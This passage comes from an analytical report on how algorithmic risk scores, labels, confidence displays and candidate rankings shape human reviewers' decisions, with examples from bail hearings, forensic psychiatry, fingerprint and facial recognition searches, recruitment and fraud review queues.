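The weaker judges also released fewer defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which the defendant had been arrested for a serious violent felony while on release. By the second working period afterwards, their release rate had dropped by about 12 percentage points. The stronger judges showed no such pattern. In Albright's model, a frightening case leads a judge to expect worse consequences from a visible mistake, which makes the judge less willing to release any defendant.

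These findings seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the tool alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge made, with or without the printout. The conflict arises partly because the studies made different comparisons. Angelova and her colleagues set the algorithm to release the same share of defendants as the judge. The Dane County study used the tool's recommendations unchanged, and the tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25%. Much of the tool's disadvantage came from unnecessary cash bail, which a more lenient cut-off would have reduced. But the scores also predicted poorly there, so a better cut-off might not have closed the whole gap.

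### Elections

Many American judges have to win elections, so a visible mistake can hurt them more when a vote is near. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct before trial changed little.

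The cost model would predict this pattern. Suppose the judge's penalty for a visible mistake is normally 5 units, but 8 in the weeks before an election. In the earlier example, the chance of misconduct above which the judge detains someone would then fall from 8% to 5%. But a judge who was stricter before an election would also agree more often with recommendations to detain, even without having read them. The pattern therefore shows that scrutiny changes agreement with harsh recommendations, but not how much of the change came from the recommendations themselves. Public scrutiny is often proposed as a way to make officials use algorithms responsibly, and here it produced more detention with no clear gain in safety.

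### Paperwork for overriding

Elections and newspapers are outside the designer's control, but the override procedure is not. A designer may ask for a written reason, require a supervisor's signature, or make one answer take longer than the other. The effect can be worked out by extending the earlier rule for correcting a pre-filled answer. Let q be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong, L the loss to the reviewer from a mistake in either direction, and c the cost of the override paperwork, all in minutes. Overriding is worthwhile when

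q × L > (1 − q) × L + c

which is the same as q > 1/2 + c / (2L). With no paperwork, the reviewer overrides whenever the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If a mistake costs 10 minutes and a written reason takes 6, the reviewer needs to be 80% sure. If the paperwork takes 10 minutes or more, the reviewer never overrides, however bad the advice looks.

Requiring a supervisor's signature adds waiting time, which raises c, but it also spreads the blame. If the supervisor takes half of the loss when an approved override turns out badly, the required certainty in the example drops from 80% to about 73%. In an office where people fear blame more than paperwork, requiring a signature could make overriding easier.

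The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to recommend immigration enforcement actions. The Guardian reported in 2024, based on training manuals obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, that officials must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation but can accept one by clicking a button, without explanation. Nobody has published how often officials would agree with the tool under a different procedure, so the rule's effect is unknown.

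Few experiments have tested how the effort of disagreeing affects reviewers' decisions. The closest is the study by Beck and colleagues, in which workers corrected fewer figures when they had to type the right value. A light requirement doesn't force agreement, since Kentucky judges who needed only a couple of words to override a recommendation overrode most of them. Most of the requirements agencies use fall between a couple of words and a written explanation, and hardly anyone has tested them.

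Requiring more paperwork for overrides may not reduce errors, even though Angelova and her colleagues found that most overrides are no better than random. Paperwork removes the overrides that reviewers feel least sure about or care least about, which are not necessarily the bad ones. In Green and Chen's loan task, the more confident participants did worse when the prediction was pre-filled. Requiring a written reason from everybody would also discourage the one judge in ten whose overrides improve on the algorithm, because writing it takes that judge as long as any other.

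Asking reviewers for a reason whether they agree or override removes the tilt toward agreeing, because c then appears on both sides of the formula. But an official who handles 20 recommendations a day and spends 6 minutes on each reason would write for two hours. Asking for a reason in a random tenth of all cases, after the official has recorded the decision, would take about 12 minutes a day, and agreeing would still take as long as overriding.

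## Numbers, bands and cut-offs in the display of risk scores

The Kentucky officers who phoned judges had a numerical score but read out only the band. Any designer who displays a prediction has to make a similar choice, because the same estimate can appear as a percentage, a number of people out of a hundred, a band, a colour or a place in a ranking.

Suppose a tool estimates the chance that each of three defendants will miss court, and gives Adams 9%, Baker 11% and Cole 40%. The designer sets the cut-off at 10%, so the tool labels Adams "low risk" and both Baker and Cole "high risk". A judge who sees only the labels has a reason to treat Adams and Baker differently (2 percentage points apart) but no reason to treat Baker and Cole differently (29 points apart).

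### What a band leaves out

How much this matters depends on how the judge weighs a missed court date against needless supervision. Suppose the high band contains 100 defendants: 60 with a risk of 11%, 30 with a risk of 20% and 10 with a risk of 40%. The average is 16.6%, and a judge who knows the average but sees only the label has to treat everyone in the band as a 16.6% risk. Under the crisis-line formula, a judge who thinks a missed court date is three times as bad as needless supervision should supervise anyone above 25%. That judge would supervise the 10 people at 40% if the screen showed percentages, but nobody if it showed only the label. A judge whose own cut-off is 15% would supervise 40 people with the percentages and all 100 with the label. A judge who shares the designer's cut-off of 10% makes the same decisions either way.

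Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the choice of cut-off as normative. Data can show how many people a given cut-off would misclassify, but not whether a 20%, 35% or 45% chance should count as high, or whether violent crimes should have a lower cut-off than others.

Percentages have weaknesses too. If 50 of 500 similar defendants missed court in the past, the estimate is 10%, but sampling error alone makes anything from about 7% to 13% plausible, a range that includes both Adams and Baker. The estimate also has to be well calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the people the tool puts at 10% do miss court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies of criminal justice tools report calibration.

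*Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health*, a 2026 paper updating a tool that predicts violence by psychiatric patients, prefers percentages to bands. It cites TRIPOD+AI, a set of recommendations on prediction models, which favours publishing individual probabilities together with measures of calibration. The paper says bands may be practical but warns that they can hide differences in risk and worsen calibration. An officer with a few minutes on the phone may reasonably prefer a single word such as "high". A court that replaces "high" with "32%" needs evidence that about 32 in 100 local people given that score would miss court, because without it the change only makes any error look more exact.

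A ranking shows the order of the cases but not how far apart their scores are. Cole, Baker and Adams would come first, second and third, but so would three people at 90%, 89% and 88%. A fraud inspector who opens the five top-ranked claims every week applies a lower cut-off in a quiet week than in a busy one, perhaps without noticing. A colour works like a band but also suggests how worried to be. If both were in red boxes, Baker's 11% would look as urgent as Cole's 40%.

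Graphs can make the number easier to use without removing it. *Using Graphs to Improve Violence Risk Communication* tested four graphs on 442 students, who recommended security levels for two offenders one risk category apart. The researchers counted a graph as effective if it led students to place the riskier offender under tighter security. By this measure, a plain bar graph of the probability was the most effective for students who were less comfortable with numbers.

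### "20 out of every 100" and "20%"

Some format changes affect decisions even though they lose no information. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) gave forensic psychologists and psychiatrists summaries of real hospital cases and asked how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of discharge. They mailed questionnaires to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law, and 409 replied.

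In one comparison, clinicians read another expert's estimate for a patient, Mr Jones. Of those who read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge him, compared with 21% of those who read that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, by Slovic, Peters and colleagues, attributes the difference to the images that the two wordings bring to mind. In follow-up studies, the percentage led people to imagine one person who would probably harm nobody, while the frequency led them to imagine the violent patients, for example "Some guy going crazy and killing someone".

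The same paper describes a laboratory game by Denes-Raj and Epstein in which players won a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean. Many chose a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 over one with 1 in 10. They knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance with more red beans. People seem to picture the beans that win, or the patients who attack, and neglect the rest. If so, "200 out of 1,000" should alarm a clinician more than "2 out of 10", though the risk is identical.

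The answer scale also affected clinicians' own estimates. When it offered finer distinctions among small probabilities, clinicians judged the same patients less likely to be violent. Instruction in how to make such judgements did not remove the effect. Clinicians also gave lower estimates when asked for frequencies than when asked for probabilities, but at any given estimate they regarded the patient as more dangerous if they had expressed it as a frequency. This complicates research that asks reviewers for an initial number and then measures how much software changes it, because the answer scale has already influenced that number.

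A related team repeated the test and only partly confirmed the effect of frequencies. Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues (2002), in *Communicating violence risk*, surveyed 226 clinical psychologists with an interest in forensic work. They reasoned that if mental pictures explained the first result, a vivid description of the violence should have the same effect as a frequency. Both made clinicians more cautious, but only those who worked in forensic facilities. People who deal with violent patients every day may have more frightening pictures to call up, or the difference between subgroups may be due to chance. Both studies used hypothetical discharges, and nearly three-quarters of the people who received the first study's questionnaire did not answer it.

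"20 out of 100" and "20%" are equally accurate, but a hospital that prints "20 out of 100" in its reports may keep more patients in hospital than one that prints "20%". Staff at both could say that they had given clinicians an accurate risk and left the decision to them.

### What people take a label to mean

Readers of a label must guess which numbers it covers, a difficulty that Mr Jones's clinicians did not have. Nicholas Scurich argues against labels in *The case against categorical risk estimates* (2018). Judges and practitioners prefer labels, and two widely used forensic instruments, the HCR-20 and the Static-99, require them, but there is no consensus on what level of risk "high risk" means.

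*Communicating violence risk during testimony* tested different ways of describing a hypothetical defendant's risk of violence on 155 people who had served on criminal juries. According to *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, a summary of the study from Palo Alto University, participants severely overestimated the chance of violence when they read only "medium risk" or only a list of the interventions the defendant needed. Someone who takes "medium" to mean the middle of a scale from 0 to 100 will think of something like 50%, but a tool's medium band may lie far below that. Once participants had a number, adding examples of base rates or visual aids made no further difference.

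The jurors' decisions on sentencing and release did not differ between formats. Perhaps they based these decisions on the offence and gave little weight to their estimate of future violence. But 155 people spread over several formats is a small sample for detecting a difference, so the null result is weak evidence that the label was harmless.

A second experiment with prospective jurors used the Static-99R, which scores men convicted of sexual offences on their risk of reoffending. Varela, Boccaccini and colleagues (2014) kept the score the same and varied how the report described it. Jurors drew different conclusions depending on whether they read a category, a relative risk or a comparison with a sample of other offenders, according to Palo Alto University's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports*. A relative risk can sound alarming without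 meaning much, since "twice the usual rate" describes both a rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 30% to 60%. Another summary from the university, *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk*, reports that lay readers also seemed more receptive to a label than to statistics.

### Decisions on either side of a cut-off

Researchers can't show judges in a real court the same defendant in two formats, but a regression discontinuity study approximates this by comparing defendants with scores just above and below a cut-off. When scores are whole numbers, researchers should subtract the usual change from one score to the next before attributing the rest of the jump to the label. If the rate of lenient bail falls by 1 percentage point with each extra point on the scale, but by 9 percentage points between the highest low-band score and the lowest moderate-band score, the label accounts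 for about 8 of those 9 percentage points.

The jump that Albright found among Kentucky judges at the line between low and moderate, before the state recommended anything, was about that size.

Whether those judges were making a mistake depends on what they knew. They never heard the score, so they learned only the word "moderate" from the tool. If moderate defendants miss court 20% of the time on average and low ones 8%, a judge who hears only the word is right to treat the two groups differently, even though two defendants on either side of the cut-off may have risks of 12% and 13%. The fault then lies in the display. A judge who saw both the number and the word would learn almost nothing from the word, and a jump of the same size would be hard to justify. Researchers who report a jump should therefore say whether the judges could see the underlying score.

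A jump also shows only that judges treat people like Adams and Baker in the opening example differently, not that they treat people like Baker and Cole the same. To test for that, researchers have to look at decisions inside a band. If judges rely on the band alone, the share of lenient decisions will be roughly flat across it and drop at its edge. If they rely on the facts of the case, the share will fall steadily as the score rises, with little extra drop at the edge.

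The method also fails if the person scoring the case knows the cut-off and can raise someone's score above it. Spanish officers, for example, may raise a VioGén score by hand. The cases just above the cut-off will then include people who worried the officer for reasons missing from the form, and who may deserve stricter treatment. An unusually large number of cases just above the cut-off is a sign of such adjustment. Kentucky's twelve yes-or-no questions probably left little room for it.

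### How a score changes the weighing of a case

A risk score can correct a reviewer's estimate of risk, but it can also lead the reviewer to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. The second effect amounts to a change of policy, because a judge has to weigh the chance of a missed court date against the defendant's liberty.

Comparing decisions with and without the score can't separate its effect on a reviewer's estimate of risk from its effect on how she responds to a given level of risk. Suppose that, without the tool, a judge detains 50% of defendants she thinks have a 40% chance of offending and 35% of those she puts at 30%. The tool then estimates 30% for defendants she would have put at 40%, and she believes it. If the tool changes only her estimate, her detention rate for these defendants falls from 50% to 35%. If the score also makes her more wary, so that she now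 detains 45% of people at 30%, the rate falls only to 45%. The total effect is then a 5-point drop, made up of a 15-point drop from the lower estimate and a 10-point rise from the added wariness.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) recruited 2,140 Americans online to make simulated decisions about releasing defendants before trial or approving government loans for home improvements. They modelled each decision in two steps. A person first forms a view of the risk, then turns that view into a decision together with other considerations, such as the harm of detention or the aim of helping low-income applicants. To test whether the risk assessment tool changed the second step, they compared how likely people were to refuse release or a loan at the same perceived risk, with and without the tool.

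The risk assessment tool changed how participants weighed risk in decisions about both defendants and loans. With defendants, participants responded more sharply to each increase in perceived risk, which widens any existing gap between groups. For example, if 10 extra points of perceived risk used to raise the chance of detention by 10 points and now raise it by 12, two groups whose average risk differs by 10 points will have detention rates 12 points apart instead of 10. In the experiment, this shift increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. With loans, participants became more averse to risk at every level, which reduced government aid by 8.3%. The tool did make people's predictions more accurate, as it had in Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, but the change in how they weighed risk worked against that gain.

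The 1.9% effect is small, and the participants were not judges or loan officers. Green and Chen reply that judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases as lay people, and that their earlier experiments matched what other researchers had seen in courts. They argue that the shift occurs because displaying risk makes it more prominent. The screen gives a figure for the chance that a defendant will miss court but none for the harm that several weeks in jail would do to him.

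In an experiment by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, summarised by Green and Chen, 340 judges passed sentence in a simulated case. Seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a well-off one. The assessment may have led the judges to treat poverty as a sign of risk rather than a reason for mercy. But Green and Chen point out that the experiment only compared decisions with and without the assessment, so the judges may just have revised their estimates of how likely each defendant was to reoffend.

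Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared Texas defendants booked just before and just after the adoption of a risk score. Release without a financial bond rose and detention before trial fell, with poor defendants appearing to account for most of the change. Violent offences before trial did not increase, though there were some signs of a small rise in non-violent ones.

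The two results can be reconciled. Poor defendants are the most likely to stay in jail because they can't pay, so any reform that replaces money bonds with other conditions will help them most, whatever judges think about poverty. In sentencing, defendants can't pay for release, so this effect doesn't arise. The Texas estimate also covers everything that changed on the date of adoption, not only the score's effect on how judges weighed each case.

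### Confidence scores on faces

When police search a photograph database for a face caught on camera, the software returns candidates, often with a confidence score for each match. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 American adults to compare a robber's face with three candidates. The candidates had "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84, which the researchers assigned at random. All three were presumably innocent people who resembled the robber.

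| Score displayed | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

The ratings followed the scores, with a gap of a full point between the top and bottom faces, but the identifications did not. Of the 149 participants, 110 picked one of the three faces as the robber, with their choices split almost evenly among the three. The abstract and discussion present the experiment as evidence that automation bias impedes identification, but the data on the scores do not support that claim.

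The null result excludes a large effect. In a parallel task with different faces, the researchers attached invented biographies to the candidates instead of scores, and 51% of those who chose anyone chose the man with convictions for similar crimes. If the score of 98 had had as strong an effect, a sample of 110 would almost certainly have revealed it, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. The interval around 34.5% runs from about 26% to 43%, so the top score may have raised a face's chance of selection by several percentage points, or not at all.

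The scores shifted participants' ratings but not their choices, which is odd. If participants had simply picked the face they rated highest, their choices would have followed the scores too. They may have treated the score as part of the answer to "how similar are these faces?" and then looked at the faces again to decide who the robber was. The scores may also have been too close together, since 84 still seems like a good match. Many participants were paying little attention, as only 21 made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item check at the end.

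All participants saw these faces with scores, so the experiment couldn't test whether three high scores made people more willing to pick someone. In signal detection terms, the scores could have lowered the evidence threshold without favouring any one face. Nearly three-quarters of participants accused an innocent man, against 57% in the task with biographies, but the two tasks used different faces. Those in the biography task were less similar to the man they were compared with, and they were Black rather than white. The 98 was always on the first face and the 84 on the last, so position may explain part of the change in ratings.

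Professional facial examiners tend to be more cautious than novices, which would protect them somewhat, but many real users are more like the participants. Stewart and Kukucka cite an American government report, according to which only 5% of the FBI agents who used the technology had completed formal training. Some fingerprint examiners, who work with similar lists, have asked for the scores to be removed.

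A score of 98 invites a misunderstanding even when the software works as intended, because it measures similarity and not the chance that the two photographs show the same person. Suppose a system gives 98 or more to 90% of true matches and to only one stranger in 100,000. In a database of a million strangers and one robber, about 10 strangers will score that high, and the robber will do so with a chance of 0.9. The chance that any one of these faces is his is then

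0.9 / (0.9 + 10) ≈ 8%

With a database of 10,000 people it would be 90%. An examiner who sees "98" without knowing the database's size can't tell these situations apart.

### Confidence in words and numbers

Software that fills in answers can display its confidence in each one, which is the information a reviewer lacks in the checking model. In the earlier example, nine-tenths of cases had a 1% chance of error and one-tenth had a 21% chance, each error wasted 30 minutes and each check took 2. A reviewer who saw "99%" beside most answers and "79%" beside the rest would know which ones to check. If the screen displayed "confident" for everything above 75%, every answer would carry the same label, and the reviewer would have only the average error rate of 3% to go on, at which checking isn't worthwhile. If overconfident software displayed 95% for the risky tenth, the reviewer would also skip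 those checks, expecting to lose 1.5 minutes per case when the true figure is 6.3.

When a display uses words such as "likely" or "probable" instead of numbers, people interpret them in different ways. Many organisations define such words by a range of numbers. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested one of these schemes on 1,202 people. Readers' interpretations matched the scheme better when they saw a number, alone or with the word, than when they saw only the word. They were also better at telling low probabilities from high ones when they saw a number.

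Words can also imply advice, which matters to a designer who wants to inform reviewers without advising them. In the second experiment of Collins and Mandel's *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (2019), words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed the probability, and numbers did the opposite. A caseworker who reads "very likely fraud" may hear advice to refuse the claim, while one who reads "80%" is more likely to ask whether 80% is enough. This evidence suggests that a verbal label such as "high risk" falls somewhere between the flags and the recommendations in the crisis-line experiment.

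Both of these studies concerned forecasts in general, so they don't show how reviewers respond to an AI system's confidence in a particular answer. The closest evidence is Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment. Participants did not demand more evidence when they saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation and cues about its uncertainty than when they saw the recommendation alone.

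## The order of candidates and cases

Even a search system that displays no scores has to put one candidate first. When police search a database for a fingerprint from a crime scene, the software ranks the most similar prints, and an examiner compares them with the original. Recruiters and fraud inspectors also work through ordered lists.

The order of a list affects reviewers' decisions in two ways. Reviewers start at the top and may stop before the end, so order affects which items they examine. They also take a higher rank as a sign that the software rated an item as more likely. If the matching fingerprint is tenth on a list, for example, an examiner may run out of time before reaching it, or may compare it carefully and still reject it because the software rated nine others as closer.

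### The position model

The effect on what reviewers examine fits a simple model:

chance of a find = chance that the reviewer examines the rank × chance that the reviewer recognises the match once they examine it

Suppose a fingerprint examiner properly compares the top candidate 90% of the time and recognises a true match in 80% of proper comparisons. The chance of finding a true match at the top is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the examiner properly compares a candidate far down the list only 45% of the time, the chance there is 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36, which is half as high even though the examiner is equally skilled at recognising a match.

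In the same model, if the examiner wrongly accepts 2% of the non-matching prints they compare, a non-matching print will lead to a false identification 1.8% of the time at the top of the list and 0.9% of the time far down. False identifications would then be twice as common at the top just because examiners compare more of the prints there, so a concentration at the top doesn't prove that examiners trust the ranking. A gap of more than twofold would suggest that examiners require less evidence for a candidate the software put first.

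Ranking is also hazardous when the culprit's prints aren't in the database, because the most similar wrong print then ranks first. In 2004, three FBI examiners and an independent expert attributed a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. He spent two weeks in custody before investigators found a man whose print matched better. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, describe the misidentification as the first error from a fingerprint database search to become known worldwide.

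### Fingerprint examiners and their candidate lists

Fingerprint software is very accurate with clean prints of all ten fingers and can identify people from them with little human help, but prints from crime scenes are often partial or smudged. In the first US government test on such prints, in 2010, the best system ranked the true match first in 66.7% of 1,114 searches, according to a review by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2017). Systems improved in a later test. The ranking also depends on what people mark on the print before the search. In an academic test that AAAS describes, adding manually marked features raised the share of true matches ranked first from 34.9% to 74%.

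Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, tested how the order of candidates in a list affects professional fingerprint examiners. They gave 23 working examiners a total of 3,680 lists, each with 15 candidates, as part of their normal casework. Some lists contained the true match, which the researchers placed at the very top, near the top, near the bottom or at the very bottom. Because the researchers chose the position, any difference in how examiners treated the match came from its place in the list and not from the quality of the print.

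The true match's position in the list affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive. False identifications were more likely at the top of the list, even when the true match was further down. Examiners also spent more time on whichever print was first, as Stewart and Kukucka note in their summary of the experiment. An earlier report on the project, *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011), adds that position mattered most when examiners spent little time on a comparison. The scores displayed for the matching prints made no difference.

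The extra time examiners spent at the top of the list fits the position model, since a hurried comparison near the bottom is only a partial examination. But the results don't rule out that examiners also required less evidence to accept the top print. An examiner who accepts the wrong print at the top may stop there, so one mistake can both implicate an innocent person and miss the culprit.

Position mattered and scores did not, perhaps because examiners treat the rank as a summary of the score, so that once they know a print came first, its score gives them little more to act on. In Stewart and Kukucka's online study, participants saw three faces with random scores, and the scores likewise affected their ratings but not their choices.

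The examiners had good reason to favour the top of the list because, as Dror and Wertheim point out, most successful matches in ordinary searches are the top candidate. By moving true matches to the bottom, the experiment broke a pattern the examiners had learned at work. This is the right way to measure the influence of order, but it shows little about how many matches a police force misses because of order. If 95% of true matches are at the top, where examiners find 72%, and 5% are far down, where they find 36%, they find about 70% overall. That is about 2 fewer in every 100 than if all the matches were at the top.

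Examiners may still skip the lower candidates, a risk that Gibb and Riemen see in any system accurate enough to put 95% of its matches first. The checking model used for pre-filled decisions explains why. Suppose half of all searches have no true match on the list. Once the examiner has correctly ruled out the top candidate, there is a 4.8% chance that the match is among the other 14, or about 0.34% for each. If a comparison takes five minutes, it is worth making only if a missed match would lose the examiner more than about 24 hours. The public may lose far more if the culprit offends again. Gibb and Riemen cite an estimate that one homicide costs society $17.25 million.

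### Longer lists of faces

Designers also choose how many candidates to display. A longer list is more likely to include the right person, but it gives the reviewer more chances to pick the wrong one. If a reviewer has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each face, the chance of at least one false match is about 10% with 10 faces and 63% with 100.

Reviewers find even short candidate lists difficult. *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (David White, 2018) describes a 2015 experiment in which the average person made an error in half of their decisions about these lists and chose the wrong face in 40%. Stewart and Kukucka report that professional facial examiners have made errors about 30% of the time in simulated searches.

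In *Humans and Algorithms for Facial Recognition*, Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018) varied the length of the candidate list in two experiments, one with inexperienced reviewers and one with experienced reviewers. In both, lists of 100 images led to more false alarms, fewer hits, lower confidence and slower answers than shorter lists. Since hits fell while false alarms rose, the long lists must have made reviewers worse at telling matches from non-matches, whether or not they also changed how much evidence reviewers required to declare a match.

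The response times suggest how this happened. Reviewers who answered correctly did so quickly. Those who searched without success seem to have guessed, often wrongly. A longer list makes an unsuccessful search more likely and contains more faces to guess from.

Adding candidates can therefore reduce the number of people that reviewers find. Suppose that lengthening a list from 10 to 100 faces raises the chance that it includes the right person from 90% to 95%, but lowers the chance that the reviewer recognises that person, when listed, from 70% to 60%. The chance of finding the person then falls from 63% to 57%. A designer who tested only the software would see the rise from 90% to 95% and conclude that the longer list was better.

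### Job applicants and review queues

In recruitment, the order of one list can affect the order of the next. Suppose two applicants are equally suitable, and 80% of recruiters who read either application would contact the applicant. The software puts Ana first, where 90% of recruiters read her application, and Ben far down, where 45% read his. Out of 100 recruiters, 72 contact Ana and 36 contact Ben. If the software learns from these contacts, it will rate Ana as twice as suitable and put her first again.

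Zhao and Wei identify this as a persistent weakness in research on AI recruitment. Records of recruiters' and applicants' behaviour mix up who was qualified, whom people preferred and who was visible. They also caution that better predictions on a company's private records do not prove that it hires better people. In the example, software that predicted contacts perfectly would reproduce the effect of its own ranking.

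Under the position model, the company can correct for position by dividing each applicant's contacts by the share of recruiters who read the application. Ana's 72 contacts divided by 0.9 and Ben's 36 divided by 0.45 both come to 80. The company needs to know the reading rates, which it can't work out from clicks alone. It could estimate them by randomly swapping applicants' positions for some recruiters, though those recruiters would sometimes get a worse list. The correction is also unreliable for applicants whose applications almost nobody reads, since a single contact can then change the result a great deal.

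In a review queue, order can decide the outcome for most cases. An office might receive 500 benefit claims a week, 50 of them fraudulent, and have time to investigate 100. If software ranks the claims and the top 100 include 30 of the fraudulent ones, the ranking is useful, since investigating 100 claims at random would find about 10. But the other 400 claims, 20 of them fraudulent, go through unexamined. Even if inspectors disagreed with the software about every file they opened, the ranking would still have decided which claimants were investigated. The agreement rate doesn't measure this influence because it counts only the files that inspectors open.

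The office would also never learn what fraud it was missing. It could fix this by replacing the last 10 claims in the weekly queue with 10 drawn at random from the other 400. If the replaced claims were fraudulent as often as the average claim in the top 100, the office would lose at most 2.5 of its 30 weekly finds. After a year, it would have checked 520 low-ranked claims and found fraud in about 26 of them. It could then estimate that roughly 3% to 7% of low-ranked claims were fraudulent.

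If reviewers eventually have to decide every case, the order determines how long people wait. Suppose an office has a backlog of 400 low-priority claims and can decide 100 claims a week. If 90 new high-priority claims arrive each week and go to the front, reviewers can decide only 10 claims a week from the backlog, and the last person in it waits 40 weeks. Deciding each claim fairly can't make up for that delay.

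### Shuffling the list

Shuffling the candidates removes the information in their position, but it can make examiners miss more matches. Suppose an examiner's chance of properly comparing a candidate falls evenly from 90% at the top of a list of 15 to 45% at the bottom, and she recognizes 80% of the true matches she properly compares. If the software puts 95% of true matches first, she finds about 71% of them. If the list is shuffled and she works in the same way, she finds 54%. To get back to 71%, she would have to properly compare 89% of the candidates instead of 67.5%, which is about a third more work.

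Shuffling also means that the closest lookalike no longer always comes first. Its chance of being properly compared falls from 90% to 67.5%, so false identifications of it fall by a quarter. But correct identifications also fall by about a quarter, from 71% to 54%. If order affects only which candidates examiners look at, shuffling is no better than asking them to compare fewer candidates. It improves their judgement only if they also accept weaker evidence for the top candidate because the software ranked it first. Whether shuffling is worthwhile therefore depends on how much of the effect that Dror and colleagues measured came from attention and how much from a lower standard of evidence. Examiners who knew that the list was shuffled might also spread their attention more evenly, in which case fewer correct identifications would be lost.

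Examiners in the national police of the Netherlands already see only the reference print, a file number and a score for each candidate. Gibb and Riemen, one of whom manages the system, report that the force is considering removing the score and shuffling the list, but they want more research on how this would affect examiners.

In the meantime, the force keeps the ranking and adds independent examiners. When an examiner reports a match, two more each compare that pair of prints without seeing the rest of the list. If those two disagree, the force can bring in three more, for a total of eight in the longest cases. When an examiner finds no match, the force edits the marked features, searches again and, if that also fails, gives the print to someone else. This protects against false identifications and missed matches, but it takes a lot of staff time. The verifiers also know that a colleague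 has already picked out the print they are checking, which may influence them as much as a high rank would.

### Hiding ranks and scores

In the fingerprint experiment, position influenced examiners and scores did not, so removing the scores while leaving the candidates in order would probably achieve little. Hiding the rank numbers would not help much either if the best candidate still came first, since experienced examiners know how the software orders its lists.

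Scores can also be very informative. *Next Generation Identification system* (Tom, Knorr and Davis, 2022) describes the FBI's validation of its fingerprint search. The gap between the first and second candidates' scores was the best indicator that the first candidate was the true match. When the gap was 1,200 or more, the first candidate was the true match in 99.3% of trials. The more accurate software has also let FBI examiners compare fewer candidates per search.

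A designer could use the gap without displaying it, for example to choose which decisions a second examiner reviews. In 1,000 searches with a gap of that size, the top candidate would be the true match in 993. If examiners wrongly rejected 1% of those true matches, they would reject about 10 true matches and at most 7 wrong candidates, so more than half of their rejections would be mistakes. Sending every such rejection to another examiner would add only about 17 comparisons. The 99.3% match rate comes from validation trials, and it would be lower in casework if more of the prints came from people who weren't in the database.

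The same information could decide how long the list should be. A wide gap might justify sending the examiner one candidate, and a narrow one might justify a shuffled list of several. The software's estimate would then influence the examiner less through the order of candidates and more through which ones were included. Examiners who learned that a single candidate meant a wide gap would also know what to expect when they received only one.

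### Viewing candidates one at a time

A designer can also show candidates separately, so that the reviewer decides about each before seeing the next. Research on police lineups suggests that this does not remove the effect of order. In *Lineup position affects guessing-based selection but not culprit-presence detection* (2024), participants watched one of two videos of a staged crime and then saw four lineups, each with one suspect and five similar-looking people. In some lineups the suspect was a culprit from the video they had watched, and in others he was a culprit from the other video, so the researchers could separate recognising a culprit from picking someone without recognising him.

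A face's position in the lineup affected whom participants picked when they were guessing, but not their ability to detect that the culprit was present, whether they saw the six faces together or one after another. Nobody had ranked the faces, so trust in software cannot explain the effect. If Heyer and colleagues are right that reviewers guess after an unsuccessful search, some of the errors at the top of ranked lists may be similar guesses. The parallel may be weak, however, because witnesses work from memory, while examiners have both prints on the screen.

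A reviewer who sees candidates one at a time has to judge the early ones without knowing whether a better one will follow, and can't compare two close candidates side by side. If the software still presents them in ranked order, the reviewer also knows that it ranked the first one highest.

### Planting known non-matches

Laboratories can add prints that they know come from someone else alongside the suspect's. If an examiner declares a match with one of these fillers, the laboratory knows it is an error, and can count such errors to estimate how often each examiner is wrong. Fillers also protect innocent suspects. Suppose an examiner who sees only the suspect's print wrongly declares a match for 20 out of 100 innocent suspects. If the laboratory adds three equally similar fillers and the same 20 errors spread evenly across the four prints, only 5 fall on suspects. The other 15 fall on fillers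 and harm nobody, provided that the laboratory keeps track of which prints are fillers.

*Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025) tested this method in two experiments with people acting as fingerprint examiners. As in the example, participants made some of their false matches to fillers, and matches to innocent suspects fell by a larger proportion than matches to guilty ones. A declared match was therefore stronger evidence of guilt than under the standard method. But a declared non-match was weaker evidence of innocence, and participants' confidence predicted their accuracy less well. The method is better suited to laboratories mainly concerned with avoiding wrongful convictions than to those whose results may be needed to clear someone.

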